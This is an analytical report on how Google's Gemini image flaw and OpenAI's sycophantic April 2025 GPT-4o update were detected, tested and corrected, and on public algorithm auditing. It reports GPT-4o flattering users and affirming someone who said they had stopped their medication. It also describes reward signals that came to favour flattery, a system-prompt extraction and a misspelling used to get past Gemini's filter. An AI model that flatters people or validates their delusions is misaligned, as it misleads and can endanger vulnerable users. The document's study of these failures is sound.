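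Much of the dispute is about what Google did deliberately. Google chose to add variety, and its staff said so openly, but it is much harder to believe that anyone intended the results. When The Verge asked for a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini returned what looked like Black and Native American women, although the first woman entered the Senate in 1922 and was white. Such pictures hide the history of discrimination, so someone campaigning against discrimination would be unlikely to want them.

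Culture could still explain why nobody stopped the launch. A team that worries mainly about one kind of bias may overlook the opposite kind, or hesitate to mention it. The former employees' accounts suggest this, but they are recollections of the company in general, not records of how it tested Gemini. Das, who complained to NPR about product managers' narrow view of diversity, had left before Google built the generator. TheWrap's *Inside the Crisis at Google* also casts doubt on the political explanations, because they assume a better-coordinated company than Google was.

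### What Google had tested

Brin attributed the image failure "mostly" to a lack of thorough testing. Google has not published its tests, but its public statements show which dangers it was considering. In its launch post, Google mentioned safeguards against violent, offensive and sexually explicit pictures and pictures of named people. Raghavan later listed much the same things as problems with earlier image generators.

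Google had its own scandal in 2015, when its photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Das thought the push for diversity was meant to protect the company from a repeat. In *Google races to find a solution*, Allyn also interviewed Yash Sheth, another former Google engineer, who said Google studied its products extensively before release, but that the testers were employees "in the same bubble".

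The bubble can only be part of the explanation, because people need no special background to see that an image of a Black Founding Father is historically inaccurate. The flaw was also common enough to show up in a small test. In the invented example above, one request for four Founding Fathers would expose it 624 times out of 625. Either nobody at Google tried such a request, or somebody did and the result did not delay the launch.

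Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, but that Google's staff probably had not had the resources to do it properly in the time available. His explanation is plausible because Google was racing to catch up with OpenAI and Microsoft, though he was judging from outside the company.

Google's filters also had a gap. They blocked requests for Nazis, but Allyn reports that "1940s German soldier" still worked. John L. misspelled "soldier" on purpose to get past the filter, so his request was closer to an attack than the ones that produced the popes and Vikings.

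After the withdrawal, Google asked for much more testing. Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety While Others Work 'Around the Clock'* (2024) describes an email asking trust and safety staff to volunteer for weekend standby so that Google could start "rapid adversarial testing" on urgent topics. That week it was also cutting fewer than 10 jobs from a trust and safety group of about 250, none of them held by people working directly on Gemini. In his memo, Pichai promised better launch procedures, stronger evaluations and more red teaming.

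### A repair that took six months

Google at first expected to restore the feature quickly. Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reported that Hassabis said on 26 February he hoped to have it back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks". MPR News wrote that Pichai had made a similar pledge in his memo, but the text Semafor printed contains no date, only a promise to keep working "for however long it takes".

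In a May interview for Bloomberg's *Google's Sundar Pichai Lays Out His AI Roadmap* (2024), Pichai said that Google was retraining its image models "from the ground up" and expected to bring the feature back in a few weeks. Google did not announce its return until 28 August, 188 days after the withdrawal, when it said in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would be back "over the coming days".

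A narrow fix should not have needed six months, since a developer can edit a model's instructions in minutes. Ars Technica suggested at the time that Google could instruct Gemini to add no variety to historical subjects, but Google would then have had to define a historical subject. A medieval English king is an easy case, but a request for American soldiers in 1943 is harder, because Black, Asian and Native American soldiers served in that war and showing only white men would also be wrong. Removing the variety for all subjects would have brought back the stereotypes. Brin claimed in early March that Gemini was already at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered, but the public could not check this for pictures of people because that feature was still off.

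Google also chose to do more than repair the old generator. Pichai told Bloomberg's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai and the Future of Search* (2024) that the company was already training its next image models and saw a chance to correct everything at once. The feature returned with one of those models, Imagen 3, so the six months included work on a new product as well as the repair. Google could wait that long because it had withdrawn only one feature. Gemini could still write text and draw other images, such as surfing dogs, and Google corrected some of the notorious written answers while the chatbot kept running.

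For the August version, Google added new evaluation sets and did more red teaming. It did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any depictions of minors. In February, anyone in most countries could use the generator for free, but in August Google brought back pictures of people first for paying subscribers, in an English early-access version.

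## How did a flattering GPT-4o update pass its tests and get withdrawn within days?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used by default. By the weekend, users were sharing screenshots in which ChatGPT called absurd business plans genius and encouraged people's delusions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

A few days after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described how it had tested it. The update did well on nearly every check. Only the hands-on testers thought something was off, and OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had liked it.

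### Five days in April

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes it, and chief executive Sam Altman announces it on X |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users post examples of flattery while staff monitor usage and feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Altman admits the problem; staff edit the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins the rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
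| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer one |

OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it explained little. Altman wrote that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The Decoder (2025) reported on 26 April that there was no official list of changes, though OpenAI mentioned better science and mathematics, a different way of saving memories, and a more active role in steering conversations.

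According to the same report, Altman had already conceded that GPT-4o "glazes too much", meaning it overpraises people, and had promised a fix. The Decoder's wording suggests he meant an old habit that the update had not fixed, but if his remark counts as accepting the flaw, detection took two days at most. Late on Sunday, about 48 hours after his announcement according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, he wrote more explicitly that the "last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". By that measure, detection took about three days and correction roughly two more. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, reported that the rollback had reached all free users by Tuesday and that Altman hoped paying users would get it later that day.

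Researchers call this flaw sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. Many users demonstrated it by asking ChatGPT about business ideas. When one proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift, ChatGPT called the plan "genius" and, according to the user's Reddit post, recommended investing $30,000. The software developer Simon Willison called this his favourite example and quoted the reply at length (Willison, 2025). *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, reports that ChatGPT told another user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). When Josh Whiton asked about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English, ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145.

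Other examples were more worrying. In one that VentureBeat (2025) reproduced, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, who the user said were sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered "good for you" and "I'm proud of you". Nolan describes a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". ChatGPT replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

Some of these conversations were set up to provoke the model. An account that often criticizes AI had posted the message about medication as an example prompt, so there may have been no patient. Such prompts show what a model will do when provoked, but not how often it does the same to people who mean what they write. Reports from ordinary use are better evidence that the flattery was common. One X user's sister, who did not work in technology, complained that she was finding it hard to trust ChatGPT.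 A Reddit user wrote that it was now telling a friend with relationship trouble that every negative thought was correct. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that when she asked for feedback on an outline, ChatGPT called her material "a game-changer".

By Sunday, users had made the comparison with Google too. One called the update "OpenAI's Gemini image disaster moment" in a post included in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

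### The wrong suspect

The first explanation to circulate was that the system prompt had caused the problem. On Monday Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found a fix. Willison asked whether anybody had saved both versions of the message. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had tricked ChatGPT into revealing them, and Willison published a comparison.

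The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one replaced this with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On 30 April Willison wrote that he had decided to believe the old instruction had caused the flattery, since OpenAI had not denied it.

OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase was not the cause. Other observers pointed out that it had been in the prompt long before the flattery became a scandal. The edit was only a stopgap while OpenAI restored the earlier model. As with Tay, the public found the flaw quickly and was then misled about its cause, this time by an OpenAI employee.

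It is also unclear how much the stopgap helped. OpenAI's longer account describes it as a way to reduce much of the harm quickly, but McLaughlin had said only that the model should be "slightly better" that day. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's Model Behavior team, answered questions on Reddit after the rollback, and VentureBeat reported her view that system prompts are too blunt a tool for shaping something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that trying to stop a model from being sycophantic might only teach it to avoid flattery when it would be obvious.

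### How training came to favour flattery

OpenAI's engineers develop many small changes to GPT-4o's training separately, test each one, and combine the promising ones in a single update. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

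The change that attracted most suspicion was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers that no user has rated, so the training procedure has to predict what users would think of them. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks OpenAI probably trained a separate model to do this. Such models normally learn from pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one, but this one would have learned from single answers that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

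Ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret, and Lambert has long wondered who clicks it. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts, and someone who has just shared a poem is a poor judge of whether praise for it is deserved.

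OpenAI's primary reward signal had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI has not described this signal in detail, but it believes that the changes in the update together weakened the signal's influence. This can happen even if nobody reduces the signal's weight, as a toy example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a user again asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The primary signal's weight is fixed at 1, and the ratings have a weight of *w*. The frank answer then totals 1.0 + 0.4*w*, and the flattering one totals 0.6 + 0.9*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 0.8.

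| Weight on ratings (*w*) | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | frankness |
| 0.3 | 1.12 | 0.87 | frankness |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.14 | frankness |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.32 | neither |
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 1.41 | flattery |

Now suppose an update combines three changes, each equivalent to adding 0.3 to the weight on ratings. Engineers who test the changes one at a time find that training still favours frank answers by a wide margin. It also favours them when any two changes are combined. With all three, the weight reaches 0.9 and training favours flattering answers instead. The margin is only 0.05, but training repeats the comparison over many rounds, so a small margin can still produce a large change in behaviour.

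The real changes were more complicated. Fresher data does not work like a weight on ratings, and OpenAI has not published any of its weights. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Lambert notes that features like memory are very hard to test because staff would have to invent users with realistic histories.

OpenAI's explanations of the cause differ in confidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams met on the Monday and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". The company's 2 May account is more cautious and attributes it to several changes. All three explanations are compatible with the toy example, in which the ratings do the damage but no single change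 is enough to cause it.

### What the checks could and could not show

Engineers had built many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some users. The winning version was called HH inside the company.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Staff were researching related issues, such as the model's tendency to mirror users and users' emotional reliance on it, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

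This gap in testing was surprising because the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, told them not to flatter users or constantly agree with them. OpenAI also didn't need to invent the idea of a test, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Almost immediately after the rollback, the developer Tim Duffy released a small public test called syco-bench. HH's flattery was obvious enough that even a rough test might have caught it.

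Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) connects the episode with cuts in safety work, citing a Financial Times report from two weeks before the release that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. The cuts may have been unwise, but they do little to explain this failure, because more time on tests aimed at malicious users would not have revealed the flattery.

Users in the A/B tests preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, choosing the one users liked best would tend to reward flattery a second time, on top of the training. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, called sycophancy the "inevitable result" of shaping personalities with A/B tests. That is too strong, because a developer can check the winner for flattery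 before releasing it. OpenAI's only such step was the hands-on check.

Lambert was surprised by how many well-respected people in AI believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and reversed the change only because of the backlash. He disagreed, because the people who train models' behaviour had told him that they were not thinking at all about keeping users hooked. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure by April 2025. Both accounts can be right if the people choosing between versions looked at return visits while the people training the model did not aim for flattery.

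### What the hands-on testers noticed

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" because some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Some had nevertheless said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a more specific account. A member of the Model Behavior team told them that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging app, to discuss sycophancy. The article places this before the decision to release HH but gives no date for the channel.

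The two accounts could both be true. Staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a result of the formal check, and OpenAI admitted that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But a complaint about over-the-top validation is a complaint about sycophancy, even if the tester describes it as a problem with tone. If the employees remember correctly, OpenAI's sentence is defensible but makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

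If testers had only an uneasy feeling about the update, OpenAI mainly needed a test that could measure what bothered them. If they had already identified the flaw, OpenAI also needed to let them stop a release.

OpenAI weighed "subjective flags" from its testers against good evaluations and happy users, and decided to launch. It later called this the wrong decision but did not say who made it. Lambert is fairly sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals, nearly all of them encouraging, and notes that models often seem odd and that it can be hard to say what is wrong with one. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the hands-on check. He is probably right, since the hands-on check existed to catch what the others missed. When the results conflicted, OpenAI had reason to investigate further, because good results on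 tests that did not measure flattery could not show that the testers were wrong.

### Why testers liked what the public mocked

The A/B test and the public outcry recorded different judgements. In the test, each person reacts to an answer to their own question. Someone who shares a business plan and is told it is brilliant would like to believe it. Goldman admits that the praise made her feel good, until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. The test data show the developer whether a user preferred the new version or came back the next day, but they leave out the plan, the praise and any view on whether the praise was deserved.

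Readers of a screenshot see both the plan and the praise and have no stake in either, so they can judge whether the answer fits the question. The joke in Whiton's IQ estimate, for example, depends on readers seeing his misspelled message above the compliment. A thumbs-up on the same exchange would have counted as a success in OpenAI's data.

Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, suggested another explanation, which Nolan quotes. She compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original in taste tests before customers rejected it. She argued that people probably prefer a flattering answer when they see it beside a plainer one, but hate flattery when it is everywhere. This may well be part of the answer, but if repeated flattery had quickly put people off, fewer of the testers should have come back each day, and more did. The test may have ended before people grew irritated, as OpenAI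 has not published how long it lasted.

An A/B test can also favor a version that a small minority of users strongly dislike. Suppose 60% of users prefer a new version, 39% mildly prefer the old one and 1% cannot stand the new one. The test will show a clear win for the new version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the 1% would be five million people, and if one in a thousand of them posted a screenshot, there would be 5,000 screenshots. The screenshots would accurately show what the most annoyed users found, even though the test was also right that most users preferred the new version.

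Jang said that some users had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-rich personality and found it inspiring for brainstorming and design. Lambert wondered whether the update might have been a better assistant for most purposes, and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate. To settle such questions, OpenAI needed someone other than the user to read a sample of the answers and judge whether the praise in them was earned, because counting more votes could not have shown this.

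### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI made a long list of promises in its two explanations. The main ones had fared as follows by late 2026.

| Promise | Carried out? |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before releases | Yes, for GPT-5; harder to follow since |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Yes |
| Treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch | Unclear |
| Give more weight to hands-on checks | Unclear |
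| Add an opt-in "alpha" trial before some releases | Unclear |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Partly |
| Let users choose between several personalities | Yes |

In July 2025 Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged for independent verification. Eight days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provided some details. It gives the main GPT-5 chat model a sycophancy score of 0.052 in offline tests, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as one of the reward signals in training. In the toy example, this is like deducting 0.3 from the flattering answer's total. With the weight on ratings at 0.9, that total falls from 1.41 to 1.11, and the frank answer wins again with 1.36. The deduction applies only to flattery that the scoring method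 recognises, so Adler's worry about less obvious flattery remains.

OpenAI also fixed the fault in its A/B tests. In early trials of GPT-5, it measured how many of a random sample of answers were sycophantic, a measure that no longer depended on whether users had enjoyed the praise. The share was 69% lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paying users. The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, not the withdrawn version, HH, so some flattery evidently remained after the rollback.

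Later documents focus less on sycophancy and more on users in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's August 2026 update, reports tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, but it has no section on sycophancy. In May 2026, OpenAI's research lead Michelle Pokras wrote that a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant had improved on sycophancy, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. But the August card does not show whether ChatGPT had become more or less sycophantic since 2025.

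The same card shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting evidence. In simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI designs to be difficult, 90.1% of the new model's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the previous model. Online experiments with live users found no increase in undesirable answers. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to results from live users than to a warning from another test. But this time the live results measured undesirable answers instead of users' approval, which makes them much better evidence. It remains unclear whether a problem with a model's behaviour has stopped a launch since OpenAI made its earlier promise.

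OpenAI has also added deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with an unreleased model and which it had not promised in 2025. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, in a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the method's estimates of how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. HH's flattery was common enough to appear in far smaller samples, but a person or a program would still have had to look for it, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test.

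OpenAI now announces modest updates. The entry in its *Model Release Notes* for the May 2026 version of GPT-5.5 Instant describes the model as easier to read and less likely to use bullet points. But the entry lists no known limitations and omits the reduction in sycophancy that Pokras mentioned on X. Users who wanted to know whether the model had become less flattering had to follow an employee's posts, much as they had in April 2025.

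By November 2025 users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used people's feedback, but outsiders cannot see those weights. The evidence about its goals is mixed. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default even though it was less flattering than its predecessor. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the new version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

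## What made these three flaws fast to catch?

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each acknowledged a flaw within about two days of the first widely shared examples. Microsoft's Tay had a command that made it copy text, Google's chatbot made hidden edits to requests for pictures, and OpenAI's training favoured flattery. These causes had little in common, so the speed must have come from how the flaws looked to users and what the companies could do about them.

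| | Tay (2016) | Gemini's pictures (2024) | GPT-4o update (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | At most 14½ hours | 20 days | About 3 days |
| Part of that time after examples began to spread | At most 3 hours | About 1 day | 1 to 2 days |
| Correction time | At least 1½ hours | Less than 1 day | About 2 days |
| Who noticed | Trolls on 4chan, then people reading Twitter | Users of X, including a former Google engineer | Users of Reddit and X, and some of OpenAI's testers before release |
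| What the evidence looked like | Public tweets | A request and the pictures it produced | A question and ChatGPT's answer |
| What the company switched off | The whole chatbot | Pictures of people | The update, by restoring an earlier model |

Detection times ranged from hours to weeks, but most of the difference is the 19 quiet days before complaints about Gemini spread. Leaving out that wait makes Gemini look much more like the other two. (For Tay, the three hours start when a user found the copying command, because the baiting before that had no lasting effect.)

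### Why examples spread

Six features helped the public catch these flaws quickly. A single output could prove the flaw, recognising it took no expertise, a screenshot could show it, other people could reproduce it, it differed sharply from what people expected, and somebody gained from publicising it. Three cases, all caught by the public, cannot show which of these features are necessary for catching a flaw quickly, and the GPT-4o update had some of them only weakly.

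Gemini is the best example of a flaw that one output can prove. The Washington Post (2024) described a viral post from the X account @EndofWokeness, in which a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man. People might have dismissed one odd picture as a glitch, but four in one set looked like the result of a rule.

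Nobody outside Google knew how often Gemini drew such pictures. When a Washington Post reporter made six ordinary requests, including ones for a teacher, an engineer and a gay couple, Gemini drew White people. Somebody who saw only those results might have concluded that Gemini had the usual bias of image generators. But the frequency didn't matter, because people objected to Gemini drawing the Founding Fathers as people of color at all. Similarly, Microsoft could hardly have defended Tay's tweets denying the Holocaust by saying they were rare.

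One flattering answer proves much less, because the user's plan might really be good. People got around this by giving ChatGPT indefensible plans and decisions. For example, Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes ChatGPT reassuring a user who claimed to have saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats.

The examples were also absurd enough that people could spot the flaws without expertise. Anyone can see that a toaster matters less than five animals, but it takes a physicist to see that ChatGPT has overpraised a theory of gravity. Spotting the error in Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers took only some school history, and recognizing Tay's insults took no special knowledge. Expertise was still useful for explaining the flaws, as the confusion over their causes showed.

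Tay's tweets were already public, but conversations with Gemini and ChatGPT are private until somebody shares a screenshot. These screenshots needed little explanation, and Willison thought the title of the Reddit post about the gag business idea was enough to explain the problem. Other harms are much harder to show in a screenshot. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that many harms in personalised systems depend on a user's history and preferences, and that nobody can fully evaluate them outside real use. A screenshot of the last reply in a three-month conversation leaves out most of what might have made it harmful.

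People can crop or fake screenshots, so it helped that doubters could check for themselves. Gemini's image generator was free in most countries, and testing it took a one-sentence prompt. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, so hundreds of millions of people could give it a terrible idea of their own. Tay's copying command worked for anyone who typed it. The companies also could not easily dismiss the complaints as hoaxes, since their own staff could reproduce the examples in minutes.

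The contrast with what people expected was sharpest for Gemini, because users already had a clear picture of a pope or a Founding Father in mind. GPT-4o users could compare its answers with those they remembered from the previous week. Altman had announced the update, so anyone who found ChatGPT strangely gushing that weekend also knew of a likely cause.

Users' memory of how an earlier version behaved doesn't last. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed flattery on versions after May. The user may have meant the version that OpenAI restored at the end of April, or may have misremembered. Either way, the comparison between versions that had been obvious in April was no longer reliable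 a few months later.

The people who publicised the flaws also benefited. Tay's attackers got offensive replies to show off. Gemini's critics got pictures that Platformer called "catnip" for right-leaning culture warriors, who had long suspected big technology companies of working against them. The psychologist Jordan Peterson and Elon Musk, who owned X and a rival AI company, amplified the posts. The New York Post put one of the pictures on its front page, and House Republicans shared the page with the caption "Joe Biden's America". People who posted GPT-4o's replies mostly got a good joke to share, but they also drew press attention, and several journalists had contacted Willison by 30 April.

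### How ordinary users investigate a system

Researchers call this kind of scrutiny everyday algorithm auditing. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2022) credits the concept to Hong Shen and co-authors, who in 2021 described how people detect, question and investigate harmful behaviour in systems they use every day. In the cases they reviewed, users often found problems that experts had missed. Experts may lack the experience to recognise a particular harm, or the harm may appear only when people use a system in a way nobody anticipated.

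To study how people notice such problems, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 23 people to look for bias in Google's image search, then keep a two-week diary of harmful behaviour they found online. The participants submitted 160 reports, 74 about problems they came across during ordinary use and 86 about problems they found by searching for them. The researchers paid $5 per report, up to $30, so the total is better evidence that people can notice problems than that they would report them without pay.

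Participants mostly compared what they saw with what they expected, and many drew on their own lives. One noticed the lack of larger bodies in pictures of groups because she was plus-size herself. Ten had trouble telling whether a bias was really there, and one admitted having no solid evidence, "just a feeling". They also disagreed. After a search for "beautiful woman", one participant thought every race was represented, while many others complained about the lack of racial diversity.

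Some participants considered results fair if they matched their idea of reality. One thought that a page of mostly white male professors would be fair if most professors really were white men. This suggests that users noticed Gemini's flaw easily partly because of its direction. A generator that made a mixed group whiter than it really was would also be inaccurate, but it would surprise fewer users.

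Users test for flattery in similar ways. The Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study looked for stock phrases of praise, asked other chatbots the same question, and checked whether ChatGPT reversed itself when they reworded a question. A start-up founder deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them. Others pretended to be someone else to see whether the verdict on their work changed. These tests are sensible, but few people run them unless they are already suspicious.

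A crowd can improve on one person's experiment. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), Li, Kingsley and colleagues analysed 17,984 tweets about four systems, including the program Twitter used to crop pictures for previews. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, found that the program seemed to favour his face over a Black colleague's. Other users then made tall images with Barack Obama at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell at the other and white space between them, which forced the program to choose. It appeared to favour McConnell even when they swapped the positions. Somebody then proposed lightening Obama's face and darkening McConnell's, to separate skin colour from other differences such as a smile or glasses.

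Few people did this sort of work. Li and colleagues classified about 10% of the tweets about cropping as offering evidence, 6% as offering hypotheses, and 69% as mainly emotional reactions. About 94% of participants tweeted only once. The researchers think the emotional reactions made the issue visible, which attracted journalists and forced a response.

Their study also includes a case in which one output could not prove the flaw. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers reported similar gaps, and within days New York's financial regulator announced an investigation. About a year and a half later it found no unlawful discrimination against women, though some critics disputed this. Comparing two spouses' credit limits can raise a suspicion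 of discrimination, but confirming it requires the bank's data and formula.

Individual users are also less effective than the famous cases suggest, and the public's advantage is mostly its size. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in a shopping chatbot. On average, 4.0% of their attempts succeeded without help, compared with 14.2% when AI tools suggested what to try. Even at 4.0%, a hundred people making one independent attempt each would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.96^100).

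However, companies need more than a striking failure. Four practitioners told Park and colleagues that they also wanted to know how much of the system people had tested, how they had produced each finding, and whether the same attack still worked after a fix. A screenshot of a pope shows the request and the result, but not how many other requests fail.

### A simple model of public reports

The number of people who will post about a flaw depends on how many meet it, how many recognise it and how many of those bother to post. As a formula:

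expected posts per day = answers given per day × share that are flawed × share of users who recognise the flaw × share of those who post

The numbers below are invented, but they show how much the result can vary for a service that gives 100 million answers a day.

| | Obvious flaw | Subtle flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with the flaw | 10% | 0.035% |
| Flawed answers per day | 10,000,000 | 35,000 |
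| Share of users who recognise it | 50% | 0.1% |
| Recognised flaws per day | 5,000,000 | 35 |
| Share who post | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected posts per day | 50 | 0.00035 |

The obvious flaw produces a post about every half hour and the subtle one about every eight years, even though the subtle flaw makes 35,000 answers a day wrong. Recognition accounts for more of this gap than rarity does. The subtle flaw is about 290 times rarer, but users who see it are 500 times less likely to recognise it, so it takes 100 million flawed answers to produce one post, compared with 200,000 for the obvious flaw.

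A larger share of users recognise a flaw when a single output proves it, when spotting it takes no expertise, and when it contrasts sharply with what they expected. A larger share post about it when it is easy to screenshot and they have something to gain. Because the model multiplies these shares, a very low value for one can keep posts rare even when the others are high. For example, a flaw in every tenth answer will produce no posts if nobody can recognise it.

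The model's most serious omission is imitation. It treats posts as independent, but after one goes viral, other people try the same request and share what they get. If each post prompts *r* more on average, 50 original posts lead to a total of 50 + 50*r* + 50*r*² + …, which equals 50/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. That is 100 posts when *r* is 0.5 and 500 when it is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the total keeps growing until people lose interest. A slightly funnier example or a better-known critic can therefore raise *r* enough to turn a few complaints into a scandal.

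With imitation added, the model can produce something like Gemini's three quiet weeks. Suppose that 1,000 spoiled sets of pictures reached users each day, 90% of users recognised the mistake, and one in 10,000 of those posted about it. That gives 0.09 posts a day, or about two in the first 20 days. If the first attracted no attention, nothing visible would happen until the second. Once a post spread, people asked for popes and Vikings to see what would go wrong, which raised both the share of requests that produced spoiled pictures and the share of users who posted.

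The Twitter data are also evidence of imitation. Tweets about the cropping program peaked at 3,378 in a day, three days after Madland's first one, and then dwindled. In 2020, users noticed that Portrait AI, an app that redraws people's photos in the style of old European paintings, made people of colour look white. Anybody could share a picture as evidence, but no celebrity took up the complaint and few journalists covered it. Li and colleagues found only 1,440 tweets about the app over 20 months, many from people just showing off their portraits. Portrait AI's flaw had most of the features that made Gemini's easy to catch, but apparently nobody with a large audience had a reason to publicise it.

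The model also leaves out private complaints to the company and warnings from its own staff. In the model, everyone who recognises a flaw minds it, but some of the Reddit users in the study by Noshin and colleagues wanted ChatGPT's affirmation, particularly those who were isolated or dealing with trauma. The model includes the number of posts, but not whether the company notices them among the complaints it receives every day.

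### Why the companies acted

A company can know about a flaw for months without removing it. Twitter explained its cropping program publicly on 1 October 2020, less than two weeks after Madland's tweet, but didn't stop using it until May 2021. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI moved much faster because the flaws embarrassed them and they had something acceptable to go back to.

Publicity embarrasses companies, which is its easier effect to see. Raghavan called some of Gemini's pictures "embarrassing and wrong", and Microsoft's name was attached to every tweet about Tay. Publicity can also settle an argument inside a company. Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, some of whom involved users in testing partly to gather evidence that would help them argue for fairness work with their own colleagues. OpenAI's hands-on testers lacked such evidence when the company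 overruled their doubts about the GPT-4o update, but those doubts were much harder to set aside after a weekend of screenshots.

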